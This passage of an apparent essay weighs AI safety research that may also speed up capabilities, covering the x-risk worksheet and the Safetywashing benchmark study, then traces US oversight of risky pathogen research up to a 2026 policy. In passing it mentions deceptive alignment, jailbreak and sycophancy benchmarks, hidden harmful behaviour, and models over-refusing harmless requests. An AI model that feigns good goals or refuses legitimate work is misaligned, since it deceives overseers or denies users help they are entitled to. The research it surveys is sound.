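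The post shares Bushnaq's premise that people who learn how to build an aligned general intelligence will learn a lot about how to build general intelligence. But it reaches the opposite conclusion, that researchers who avoid everything that might advance capabilities may also avoid everything that could solve alignment. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to abandon the work, but less so for Soares, who wants the research to continue in private.

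Byrnes accepted many of these drawbacks but objected to the post's advice to stop worrying about timelines and think only about reducing risk. If faster progress increases the risk, researchers cannot sensibly ignore it. Some projects speed up AI very little and do a lot of good, while others speed it up a lot and do little good, and telling them apart requires considering both effects. Byrnes decides case by case what to publish, although he finds this stressful and never knows whether he has chosen correctly.

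He is right that a blanket rule would be worse. The post also gives no estimate of how much delay withdrawal achieves, so it does not show that the downsides are always larger. But careful judgement takes time, so Nanda's advice to newcomers still holds, though an established researcher with an unusually important result has much more reason to stop and think.

A law could avoid much of the problem with individual withdrawal, because it would also apply to people who do not worry about AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty, initially between the United States and China, that would restrict research likely to advance general AI capabilities significantly towards superintelligence. An international body could monitor and review some of this research and ban anyone in the participating countries from carrying out or sharing the rest. The restrictions depend on what the research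 would do, whatever its purpose. If Bushnaq is right about interpretability, officials would eventually have to decide whether to restrict some of the research that alignment needs most.

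## The case for accepting only work that helps safety more than capabilities

Some researchers want to avoid choosing between publishing a risky result and keeping it secret. They would choose projects that advance safety more than capabilities, an approach called differential progress, and then publish freely.

The idea is older than today's language models. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) take the word "differentially" from a 2002 paper on human extinction by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They point out that a more intelligent AI system makes fewer careless mistakes but can also do more damage if it has bad goals or if someone misuses it. When a method raises both a model's safety score and its intelligence, it is therefore hard to tell whether the overall danger has fallen. Because plenty of other people already work on capabilities, Hendrycks and Mazeika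 want safety researchers to concentrate on improvements that would not have happened by default.

Accepting only work that helps safety more than capabilities would change what some safety researchers work on. For example, a truthful model needs to be accurate, to know how likely it is to be right, and to be honest. Every AI company already wants accuracy, so Hendrycks and Mazeika would leave that to the companies and work on the other two. They also object to training models on whatever users prefer, because users prefer smarter models.

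### An invented example

Suppose a model scores 50 on a safety test and 50 on a capabilities test. Method A raises its safety score to 60 and leaves its capabilities score at 50. Method B also raises safety to 60, but raises capabilities to 58. Judged by the safety test alone, the methods are equally good. Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer method A, and the most cautious version of their advice, which is to avoid general capability gains altogether, would rule out method B.

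Their looser advice is to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities. How this applies to method B is less clear, because the safety and capabilities tests have no common unit. Safety rose by ten points and capabilities by eight, so method B seems to have helped safety more. If the capabilities test were scored out of 200 instead of 100, the same improvement would be 16 points, and method B would seem to have helped capabilities more.

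Comparing the model with other models avoids this problem. If models that score one point higher on capabilities usually score one point higher on safety, a model that scores 58 on capabilities should score about 58 on safety without any special effort. Method B then raises safety only two points above the expected score, while method A raises it ten.

However, this comparison can mislead if safety usually gets worse as capabilities improve. If safety usually falls by half a point for each point gained in capabilities, a model that scores 58 for capabilities would be expected to score 46 for safety. Method B then beats the trend by 14 points and looks better than method A, even though it made the model more capable. Researchers therefore need to report the changes in both safety and capabilities, not only a ratio or a distance from the trend.

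### The worksheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a worksheet of 15 questions for researchers to answer about their own papers. They call it an "x-risk sheet", after existential risk, the risk of something that permanently limits humanity's potential. In 2023 a team that included Hendrycks filled one in for a paper about reading and steering what goes on inside language models.

In questions 1 to 4, researchers explain how the work should reduce existential risk, which dangers it reduces directly, and how it might help indirectly, for example by making safety features cheaper. They then describe a future scenario in which it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. The 2023 team hoped to prevent deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to have good goals until it is powerful enough to pursue its real ones. They added that their methods might reveal when an AI had acted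 recklessly, judged by its own estimate of the harm. For the scenario, they wrote only that the work reduces the danger from rogue AI, especially deceptive AI.

In questions 5 to 8, researchers tick a box for each sign that the work may not matter in practice:

- The results depend on strong assumptions or delicate settings, or nobody has shown them on leading models.
- No practical system is ever likely to do the task much better than people.
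- The approach depends heavily on hand-built parts, expert supervision or human reliability.
- The approach costs a lot in capabilities or economic value, so companies might adopt it only if the law required it.

The next six questions are about capabilities. Question 9 asks how the work improves safety more than capabilities. The 2023 team replied that they left the underlying model unchanged and only slightly adjusted its behaviour, so they did not broadly improve its general capabilities. Question 10 requires researchers to name a way their work could speed up capabilities or bring existential risks closer. The team answered that people might worry less about deceptive AI and race harder to build AI.

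Researchers tick the boxes for questions 11 to 14 if, in order, the work advances tasks that capability researchers usually study, it helps research towards general goals such as reasoning, efficiency or helpfulness, the skill is correlated with general intelligence or education in humans, and the safety gain comes with a capability gain. The team left the last two boxes empty. In question 15, which is for any other comments, they argued that they had made progress on deception and that researchers should pay more attention to competition between AI developers.

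Few methods could do well on every question. Casper's techniques that lower a model's performance would do well on questions 11 to 14 but badly on question 8, and a method with a negative alignment tax would do the reverse. An ideal method would make a model safer while barely changing its performance.

Researchers grade their own work on the worksheet, which has no pass mark. Some are candid. In a sample worksheet for a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally, Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that the project also made GPT-2 run more efficiently, which helps capability research. Other answers are hard to check. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (Hou and Green, 2023) discusses how the values of individuals, organisations, nations and the world affect one another. Its answer to question 9 is that the framework encourages people to consider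 safety in its social context before they improve capabilities, a claim that may be true but that no reader could test.

The people who know a project best also have the most reason to overlook its side effects. In answering question 10, the 2023 team wrote about complacency but did not mention that a company might use the team's methods to find faults in its own models and build better ones. A reviewer from outside the team might have raised this.

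### How *Safetywashing* tests a benchmark

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wanted researchers to measure how much a method improves a safety score, and then check whether it also improves scores that correlate with general capabilities, such as accuracy at recognising images. This works only if the safety score measures something other than capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks conceived and co-wrote, tested whether this is true of common safety benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. The title refers to presenting an improvement in capabilities as an improvement in safety.

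The team first gave each model a single capabilities score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, which covered subjects such as common sense, medicine and mathematics. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

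They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total that best separates the models. It gives each benchmark a weight, written *w*, and chooses the weights so that the totals vary as much as possible from model to model, while the squares of the weights add up to 1. If *B* is a model's rescaled result on a benchmark, its capabilities score is:

*w*₁*B*₁ + *w*₂*B*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*₁₂

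This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which had not had chat training, it accounted for 78%. The chat models' scores, where zero is the group average, ranged from −7.56 for the smallest version of Qwen 1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Next, the team ranked the models by capabilities and by their results on each safety benchmark, reversing some results so that higher always meant safer. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. Without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. For example, if two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two,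 the correlation is 0.9.

For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, is about 0.82. The capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that a safety benchmark with a similarly high correlation mostly measures capabilities, and they called anything below 0.4 low. A negative correlation means that more capable models do worse on safety. These are some of their results for chat models:

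| Safety benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers like those people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.29 |
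| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

QuALITY is on the list because researchers have used it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities. The team also compared the safety scores with the computing power used to train the models, where they could estimate it, and found much the same pattern.

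Benchmarks on the same subject sometimes gave opposite results. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations in ETHICS, but they did not behave better in MACHIAVELLI's games. Ren and colleagues concluded that people cannot reliably tell by argument which safety problems are separate from capabilities, and have to measure the relationship. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the study, advises researchers to work on problems that larger models will not solve anyway.

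A low correlation with capabilities does not make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test scored at random would have a correlation near zero. The WMDP result is also less surprising than it looks, because the benchmark tests dangerous knowledge and gives lower safety scores to models that know more. The result shows that more capable models have more of this knowledge, but not that they are more willing to help an attacker.

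### Later evidence

The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, so its figures describe the field as it was in 2024, but later studies support its main findings. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single factor accounted for 79% of the variation in scores among a group of frontier models, so summarising capabilities with one number still makes sense.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capabilities benchmarks than to one another, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was negative. The team found similar patterns in models released before and after October 2024.

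One example is BBQ, a test of bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model, so a company could appear to have reduced bias when it has only improved the model's reasoning.

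Safety is harder than capabilities to reduce to one number. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three separate abilities. A single safety factor explained only 47% of the variation. Desai and colleagues also found that models which refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones. A method can therefore raise one safety score while lowering another, so researchers have to say which kind of safety they mean.

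Other evidence gives reason to doubt the exact correlations. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks for AI agents. Across their first nine models, the ability to recognise harmless behaviour as harmless correlated at 0.85 with general knowledge, but the correlation fell to 0.16 when they expanded the set to 20 models. When they compared models from the same developer, the correlations between capabilities and two other measures of safety averaged near zero.

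Eight of the 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* were different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so the models were not 26 independent pieces of evidence. Even with 26 unrelated models, a measured correlation of 0.33 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6. The high correlations are too strong to be due to chance, but the sample is too small to reliably distinguish low correlations from moderate ones.

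Some correlations between benchmarks may also reflect how they are scored. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same scoring method often resembled each other more than benchmarks on the same subject did, especially when an AI model graded the answers. Scoring cannot explain all of the correlations, because an AI model also grades MT-Bench, which correlated highly with benchmarks scored in other ways.

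Researchers have begun to use the results to choose their tests. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the data and code from *Safetywashing* for its own comparison of safety benchmarks. This is a more modest use than deciding which projects should go ahead. A funder could go further and ask applicants to report a method's effect on both safety and capabilities. That would make it harder to describe capability work as safety work, which Ren and colleagues think researchers have an incentive to do when they apply for grants.

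### One method on one model

A correlation across many models shows what tends to change as companies build better ones, but not what happens when a researcher applies one method to one model. TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.81 with capabilities, which suggests that they rise mainly when models become more capable. But the 2023 paper that included the completed worksheet had already reported a higher score without changing the model. Its method read the model's internal states to judge which answers were true, and got about 70% of the questions right, compared with 30% when the model's answers were scored in the standard way.

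Ren and colleagues discuss a similar case, the Brier score, which is a common measure of how good a model's probability estimates are. It combines the model's accuracy with its calibration, meaning how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. The score can fairly compare two methods on the same model. Across different language models, however, its correlation with accuracy was about 0.96, so a company could improve its score just by building a better model. A measure of calibration alone had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.20.

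They accept that researchers could avoid the problem by always comparing methods on the same model. But they do not expect everyone to do this, because research on how well image models handle damaged pictures began with measures that allowed for capabilities and later drifted away from them. They would prefer benchmarks on which a more capable model has no advantage. Their concern is a good reason to distrust a company that uses TruthfulQA to advertise a new model's safety. It matters less to a researcher choosing a project, who can keep the model the same and measure both safety and capabilities.

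In an online discussion, Hendrycks agreed that conceptual analysis cannot separate safety from capabilities, but said that measurement can. Researchers could test whether a method improves a model's results on general tasks, on a safety goal such as finding harmful behaviour deliberately hidden in the model, or on both. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) gives some support to this, reporting that training aimed at safety made AI agents much less vulnerable than an improvement in general capabilities would predict.

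But measuring a model before and after a change cannot show what other people will do with the idea behind it. The description of induction heads inspired two teams working on capabilities, yet it did not change any model's score. A defence against prompt injection may also leave scores on general tasks unchanged while helping a company sell more agents. When others worried that interpretability research might advance capabilities, Hendrycks asked them to name one major advance that interpretability had decisively influenced. That is a reasonable challenge, but answering it requires historical evidence that benchmarks cannot provide.

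RLHF at first lowered GPT-3's scores on standard language tests. Judged by those tests, it would have passed as safety work with no capability side effect, even though it made the model much more useful. Ouyang and colleagues would have had to tick the box for question 12 on the worksheet, because that question lists helpfulness and following clear instructions among the general goals. The worksheet would have been a better warning than the test scores, provided that the researchers answered it honestly.

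### Work that would fail

The strict rule would exclude some work that people may need. For example, training AI to reason better about philosophy, or to notice its own mistakes, deliberately advances capabilities. One critic in an online discussion thought it would be a bad idea to avoid all safety work that improves capabilities, such as RLHF and reliability research.

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue against advancing capabilities in order to study future dangers. They say that many important and neglected safety problems do not require this, and that safety researchers can wait for others to improve capabilities and then use the results. This is good advice for someone who could work equally well on several problems, but it is less convincing if an excluded problem is essential or needs a capability that companies are not trying to develop.

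The hardest case is scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Scores on GPQA and QuALITY, two benchmarks that researchers use to study it, had correlations of 0.78 and 0.89 with capabilities. Ren and colleagues conclude that many methods developed with such benchmarks are really ways to make models better at answering questions. Supporters of the research reply that people will have to supervise superhuman systems even if the benchmarks correlate with capabilities.

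Both could be right. The correlations show that these benchmarks do not separate good supervision from general ability, so a higher score is poor evidence of progress on safety. But the correlations do not show that the problem is unimportant or that larger models will solve it. A better test might have people supervise a model that sometimes tries to mislead them, and measure how often they catch it. Until such tests exist, a rule based on current benchmarks could reject useful work on oversight along with work that only improves capabilities.

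## The case for outside review, and how biosecurity's version has fared

Researchers who publish freely, keep risky results private or fill in a worksheet about their own papers all decide for themselves whether their work is worth the danger. Supporters of outside review want someone else to decide, preferably before the work begins. Biologists in the United States have worked under rules of this kind since 2012, which have changed several times.

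### Why researchers should not be the only judges

Researchers have reasons to overrate their own projects. They chose the question because they thought it mattered, and a striking result brings them papers, grants and promotion. If the work causes an outbreak, most of the harm falls on people who had never heard of the project. Even an honest scientist can therefore accept a risk that the public would refuse.

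The argument is stronger when many teams could do the same experiment. Suppose ten laboratories could each run an experiment that would cause more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A single committee equally prone to this mistake would have only a 10% chance of approving the experiment. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

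By the same arithmetic, a committee does worse than laboratories deciding separately when the experiment is good. If each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, at least one of the ten will almost certainly go ahead, but a committee with that error rate would block it everywhere one time in ten. Outside review therefore makes most sense where one mistake could be catastrophic and losing a good experiment would do fairly little harm.

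Supporters of outside review want it to happen early because later reviewers have fewer decisions left to make. Once a team has made a more dangerous pathogen, the pathogen can escape, and several people know how to make it again. In the 2011 and 2012 dispute over bird flu papers, officials argued about publication after the scientists had finished the experiments.

But reviewers have their own incentives. An agency that funds research wants its programme to produce results, so it may be too lenient. A separate regulator would take the blame for an outbreak but not for a vaccine that nobody developed, so it may be too strict. Reviewers also usually know less about the work than the people who proposed it. Much of the dispute in biosecurity has been about who should review projects and who decides which ones get reviewed.

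### From a list of pathogens to a funding pause

In a 2004 report, the US National Research Council introduced the phrase "dual use dilemma" and named seven kinds of "experiments of concern" that it thought should be reviewed before anyone carried them out. These included experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen resist treatment or spread more easily. The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, which helped to define dual-use research of concern (DURC).

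Binding rules came in March 2012, during the bird flu dispute. Akst reported in *Risky Research Review* at the time that federal agencies now had to review all the studies they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including work already under way. Reviewers looked for seven outcomes much like those in the 2004 report. A second policy, in September 2014, made universities responsible for finding such research in their own laboratories.

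A list of pathogens is easy to apply, because scientists know which pathogens they work with. But it covers only the dangers officials have already thought of. Associated Press' *US issues new rules for university germ research* (2014) pointed out that the list left out SARS and MERS, two coronaviruses that had caused deadly outbreaks. At least one university was already looking at dual-use research more broadly than the rules required.

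The government went beyond the list within a month. In October 2014, after staff at federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox earlier that year, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. During the pause, officials commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and asked the advisory board for recommendations. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework.

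### What the P3CO committee reviewed

P3CO came closer than the earlier rules to what supporters of outside review wanted. Before an agency in the department funded a project that it could reasonably expect to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, it had to send the proposal to a committee drawn from across the government. The committee asked whether the likely benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. It could recommend funding the project, funding it with changes or refusing it.

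By the usual public count, only three projects had reached the committee by the end of 2022. Two were long-running bird flu projects, led from Wisconsin and Rotterdam, which the committee approved in 2018. The department kept its reviews confidential, so the public learned of these approvals only in February 2019, when *Science* reported them. The committee is not known to have refused any project outright.

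Three projects in five years could mean that very little research was dangerous enough to need review, or that dangerous research was not reaching the reviewers. Two disputed projects suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right, although neither shows that the committee would have stopped the work.

One was research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, supported through a nonprofit called EcoHealth Alliance. Scientists in Wuhan modified some of the viruses, but NIH staff did not expect this to produce an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, so they never sent the work to the committee. They instead told EcoHealth to report any modified virus that grew much better than the original. In 2023 the health department's inspector general found that NIH had given EcoHealth little guidance on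 how to follow this instruction, and that neither organisation had monitored the work effectively. The viruses in these studies were only distantly related to the one that causes Covid, so the case provides little evidence about how the pandemic began.

In the other project, Boston University scientists combined parts of two variants of the Covid virus in 2022. University officials said the government had not funded the study, which would put it outside the rules, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. NIH said it would look into whether the scientists should have asked for a review. The university also argued that the new virus was less deadly to mice than the original strain, so the danger of the experiment was in dispute too.

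The two projects failed to reach the committee for different reasons. In the Wuhan case, the agency paying for the research also decided whether anyone else should examine it. In the Boston case, the rules applied only to federally funded research, and the university said the project had no federal funding. Better reviewers would not have solved either problem, because the committee never received the projects.

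P3CO's definition was also narrow, covering only pathogens likely both to spread uncontrollably and to cause serious disease or death. Covid kills only a small fraction of the people it infects, yet it spread widely enough to do enormous harm worldwide. In September 2022 the advisory board therefore proposed reviewing research on pathogens with lower fatality rates too, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, added in January 2023 that the department had never explained what it meant to "reasonably anticipate" a dangerous result. Two officials could therefore disagree about whether to send the same proposal on for review.

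Scientists who wanted tighter rules were also critical. In December 2022, Pannu, Palmer and colleagues called for a "policy reset" in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*. One of them, Marc Lipsitch, is an epidemiologist who has argued for stricter control of this research since the bird flu experiments. He thought the advisory board's draft made important advances but left many problems unaddressed.

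### The 2024 policy and the order to replace it

In May 2024 the White House combined the rules on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens into one policy with two categories. The first covered dual-use research of concern, and the second, which required stricter review, covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy applied to more experiments than the earlier rules but was narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

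Lipsitch gave the new guidance an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would not receive detailed information about the risky projects. COGR, an association of research universities, warned its members to expect a substantial increase in the number of projects they would have to review.

Universities had a year to prepare for the policy, which took effect on May 6, 2025, one day after President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and suspend work that might fall into that category until a new policy was ready. It allowed 120 days to write the new policy, but the government took more than 14 months.

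Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but other experts thought its wording was vague enough to stop low-risk studies with large potential benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. In June 2025, NIH told its grant holders that it would end or suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The notice took effect immediately and defined this research as making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, according to the University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025).

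NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025. About half involved experiments on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Scientists do not usually expect tuberculosis to cause a sudden pandemic, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Some of the other projects studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly. NIH later suspended at least several more studies.

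### The 2026 policy

The policy that replaced the 2024 rules carries the date July 20, 2026, and the government announced it eight days later. In it, the United States Government defines dangerous gain-of-function research by seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening the immune response to it, or making a vaccine less effective
- helping it resist drugs and other treatments, or avoid detection
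- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an agent that is eradicated or extinct

The first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. These could in theory threaten all life on Earth. No government had formally banned this work before, according to Huxiu, and some scientists think a ban is premature. The last outcome would cover a reconstruction of the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic, which a team led by an NIH scientist worked on in 2012.

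These are almost the same seven outcomes as in the 2012 policy, which required a review of any project that might produce one of them in any of 15 listed agents. The 2026 policy applies to any agent. It bans federal funding for the riskiest of these projects and requires a review of the others, but only where the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences". These include a surge in admissions that overwhelms hospitals, trade losses, damage to farming and the release of dangerous information.

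Officials describe this as a move from using a list to judging risk. An undiscovered coronavirus would be covered from the start, unlike SARS and MERS in 2012. But scientists can no longer rule out a problem by checking a list. Anyone working with a microbe that can harm people, animals or plants has to predict what the experiment might produce and how much damage that could do.

### Prohibited and potential research

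The policy divides risky projects into two classes. Research that could seriously harm society is prohibited if it seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so. Research that could produce one of the outcomes, with similar consequences, is classed as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. The government may fund a project in this second class only after reviewers have checked that it does not belong in the prohibited class.

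The difference is largely one of probability. An outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and does not count if they think it technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no figures for any of these terms, so two experts could agree that an experiment has a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible and still disagree about whether to allow it. One could call that a non-trivial likelihood and send the project for review, while the other could call it a substantial risk and reject it.

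### From the investigator to the review board

Before applying for federal money, the scientist in charge of a project (the principal investigator) must classify the research as "prohibited," "potential" or neither, and confirm that classification in writing. An official at the research institution must then certify, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate.

If the project may be dangerous, the investigator works with the institution's review entity, a group of at least five people who understand the science and have no conflict of interest. Together they do an initial analysis of the project's risks and benefits. If a federal agency is interested in funding it, they write a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The plan must describe the safeguards, such as limits on who can enter the laboratory, and any changes to the experiments needed to keep the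 work out of the prohibited class.

The agency sends these documents to one review board that serves the whole government. Its members must include experts in subjects such as microbiology, laboratory safety, ethics and law enforcement, and the board must publish their names. It should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days for certain urgent projects. The funding agency then makes the decision.

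After approval, the institution must check at least once a year that the team is following the plan. If the work unexpectedly appears to fall into the prohibited class, the investigator must stop immediately and inform the funding agency within 24 hours. Someone who fails to recognise and report such research can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years. The institution can face the same penalties.

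NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued in an article that Huxiu describes that funding agencies would no longer be able to judge their own work. That is partly true. The board will see proposals from every agency, and it can check projects that the investigators themselves called harmless, which the P3CO committee had no routine way of doing. But the funding agencies create the board, government officials can sit on it, and it only makes recommendations. The Executive Office of the President also makes the final decision on how each agency carries out the policy.

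The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would separate the reviewers further from the funders. It would create an independent board, and agencies would need the board's approval before funding high-risk research. A committee sent the bill to the full Senate in September 2025. If enacted, it would also be harder for the next president to replace than an executive policy.

### How much the audits could catch

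Most projects will never reach the board, because their investigators will attest that the work is not dangerous. The board may randomly audit up to 25% of these attestations each year. Whether that is enough depends on what the audits are for.

Suppose investigators submit 1,000 negative attestations in a year and ten of them are wrong. If the board audits 25% and recognises every mistake it sees, it will find two or three on average. It would have about a 6% chance of missing all ten, so it would probably learn that investigators were making mistakes. But any particular dangerous project would still have a 75% chance of not being audited. If the board had time to audit only 5%, it would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

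Random audits are better at measuring how well the system works than at stopping a rare catastrophe. They may also make investigators more careful, since a laboratory can lose its funding over a false attestation. Funding agencies must also look for dangerous proposals that investigators and institutions have missed. If the critics are right, that check failed in the Wuhan case, although NIH would now apply a broader definition.

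### Whether the new system is running

Agencies had until October 18, 2026 to set up the review board, counting from the date on the policy. Their deadline for publishing detailed guidance is less certain because the policy gives them 180 days in one section and 120 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ended on November 17. In late September the guidance had not appeared, and CITI Program, a training organisation, was still preparing scientists for it (*Understanding the New USG Policy for High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). It is unclear whether the agencies met either deadline.

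The delay is holding up scientists' work. NIH announced in July 2026 that the suspended projects would stay suspended until the board and the guidance were in place, and some teams had already been waiting for about a year. The government also issued new rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, under the same executive order, on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*.

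### What the rules do not reach

The ban applies to federally funded research. A university that receives any federal money for life sciences must also look for dangerous work funded by others and report it to the government once a year, but the policy only encourages the university to stop such work. A company or private institute without federal funding has no duty to report, although ignoring the policy could make it harder to get federal money later.

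The new rules would affect the disputed projects of the P3CO years in quite different ways. The government could not fund the work in Wuhan, since the policy also bans federal funding for life-science research in certain countries, including China. Boston University would have to assess its experiment and report it if the university judged it dangerous or potentially dangerous. Even then, the policy would not prohibit the experiment if the university was right that no federal money paid for it.

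The government acknowledges that it needs new legislation to stop all such research, and a working group will look at how to manage the privately funded part. Similarly, scientists with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that screen their orders, but a private laboratory can buy elsewhere. Suppliers that screen compete with others that save money by not screening.

Purely computational research is also exempt from the ban, unless it involves one of the restricted countries or organisations. A scientist may use software to design a new biological agent, but needs to follow the policy if the proposal includes plans to make the agent in a laboratory. The advisory board discussed in 2022 whether someone could use software to work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)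 reported that, for now, a group of officials from several agencies will monitor the use of AI in biology.

A practical reason for this exemption is that computer models are used throughout biology, and a design on a computer cannot escape and infect anyone. But a file is much easier to copy than a virus, and whoever eventually makes the agent may not need a federal grant. The exemption makes more sense if the main danger is a laboratory accident than if it is deliberate misuse.

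### Too weak and too strict

Some critics of biosecurity review say it let dangerous work go ahead, and others say it discourages useful work. Both can be true, because a badly drawn rule can miss a risky project while stopping a harmless one.

There is good evidence that the earlier rules missed projects that deserved a closer look. The 2012 list left out two dangerous coronaviruses, the P3CO committee saw very few proposals, and outsiders could not check the committee's reasoning because of its secrecy. The evidence that this caused harm is much weaker. Nobody has shown that an experiment which avoided P3CO review started an outbreak, and scientists still disagree about whether Covid came from a laboratory or from animals. But five years without a proven disaster offers little reassurance, because the feared event is rare and could kill millions of people.

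The strongest evidence for the other complaint is the list of projects that NIH suspended in 2025. Stopping work on antibodies and a treatable, slow-spreading disease is hard to explain as protection against a pandemic. But NIH suspended these projects under a broad definition before the new review board existed, so they mainly show the harm of stopping research first and reviewing it later. A working board might quickly clear many of them.

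Scientists expect the 2026 policy to discourage research too. The American Society for Microbiology supports strong oversight but warned that the policy's broad categories could make it harder to respond to future outbreaks (ASM 2026). The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect, prevent and treat disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

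*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. She also points out that scientists often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. This is a serious problem for a policy that can punish them for failing to recognise an unexpected danger.

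Few scientists are outside both camps on this question, but Lipsitch comes close. He has campaigned for stricter rules for more than a decade, yet he told Reardon that agencies could carry out this policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism is more damaging than a general objection to regulation because he wants the policy to succeed.

The penalties are likely to make institutions cautious. A university that wrongly calls a project harmless could lose federal funding for years, but it loses little if it wrongly flags a harmless project as potentially dangerous and the scientist has to wait several months. Many universities will probably send doubtful cases to the board, which could then struggle to meet its 90-day target. Some scientists may choose a different project to avoid the wait. Experiments that scientists decide not to propose are hard to count,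 so the lost research could be substantial without appearing in any official report.

Clear guidance would reduce both kinds of mistake. Examples of projects on each side of the line would help scientists who study tuberculosis or antibodies, and would make it harder to describe a dangerous project as routine. The board must publish an annual report on its recommendations. If the report explains the board's reasons, scientists will be able to learn from earlier decisions, which they could not do under the confidential P3CO reviews.

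### From weighing each project to a ban

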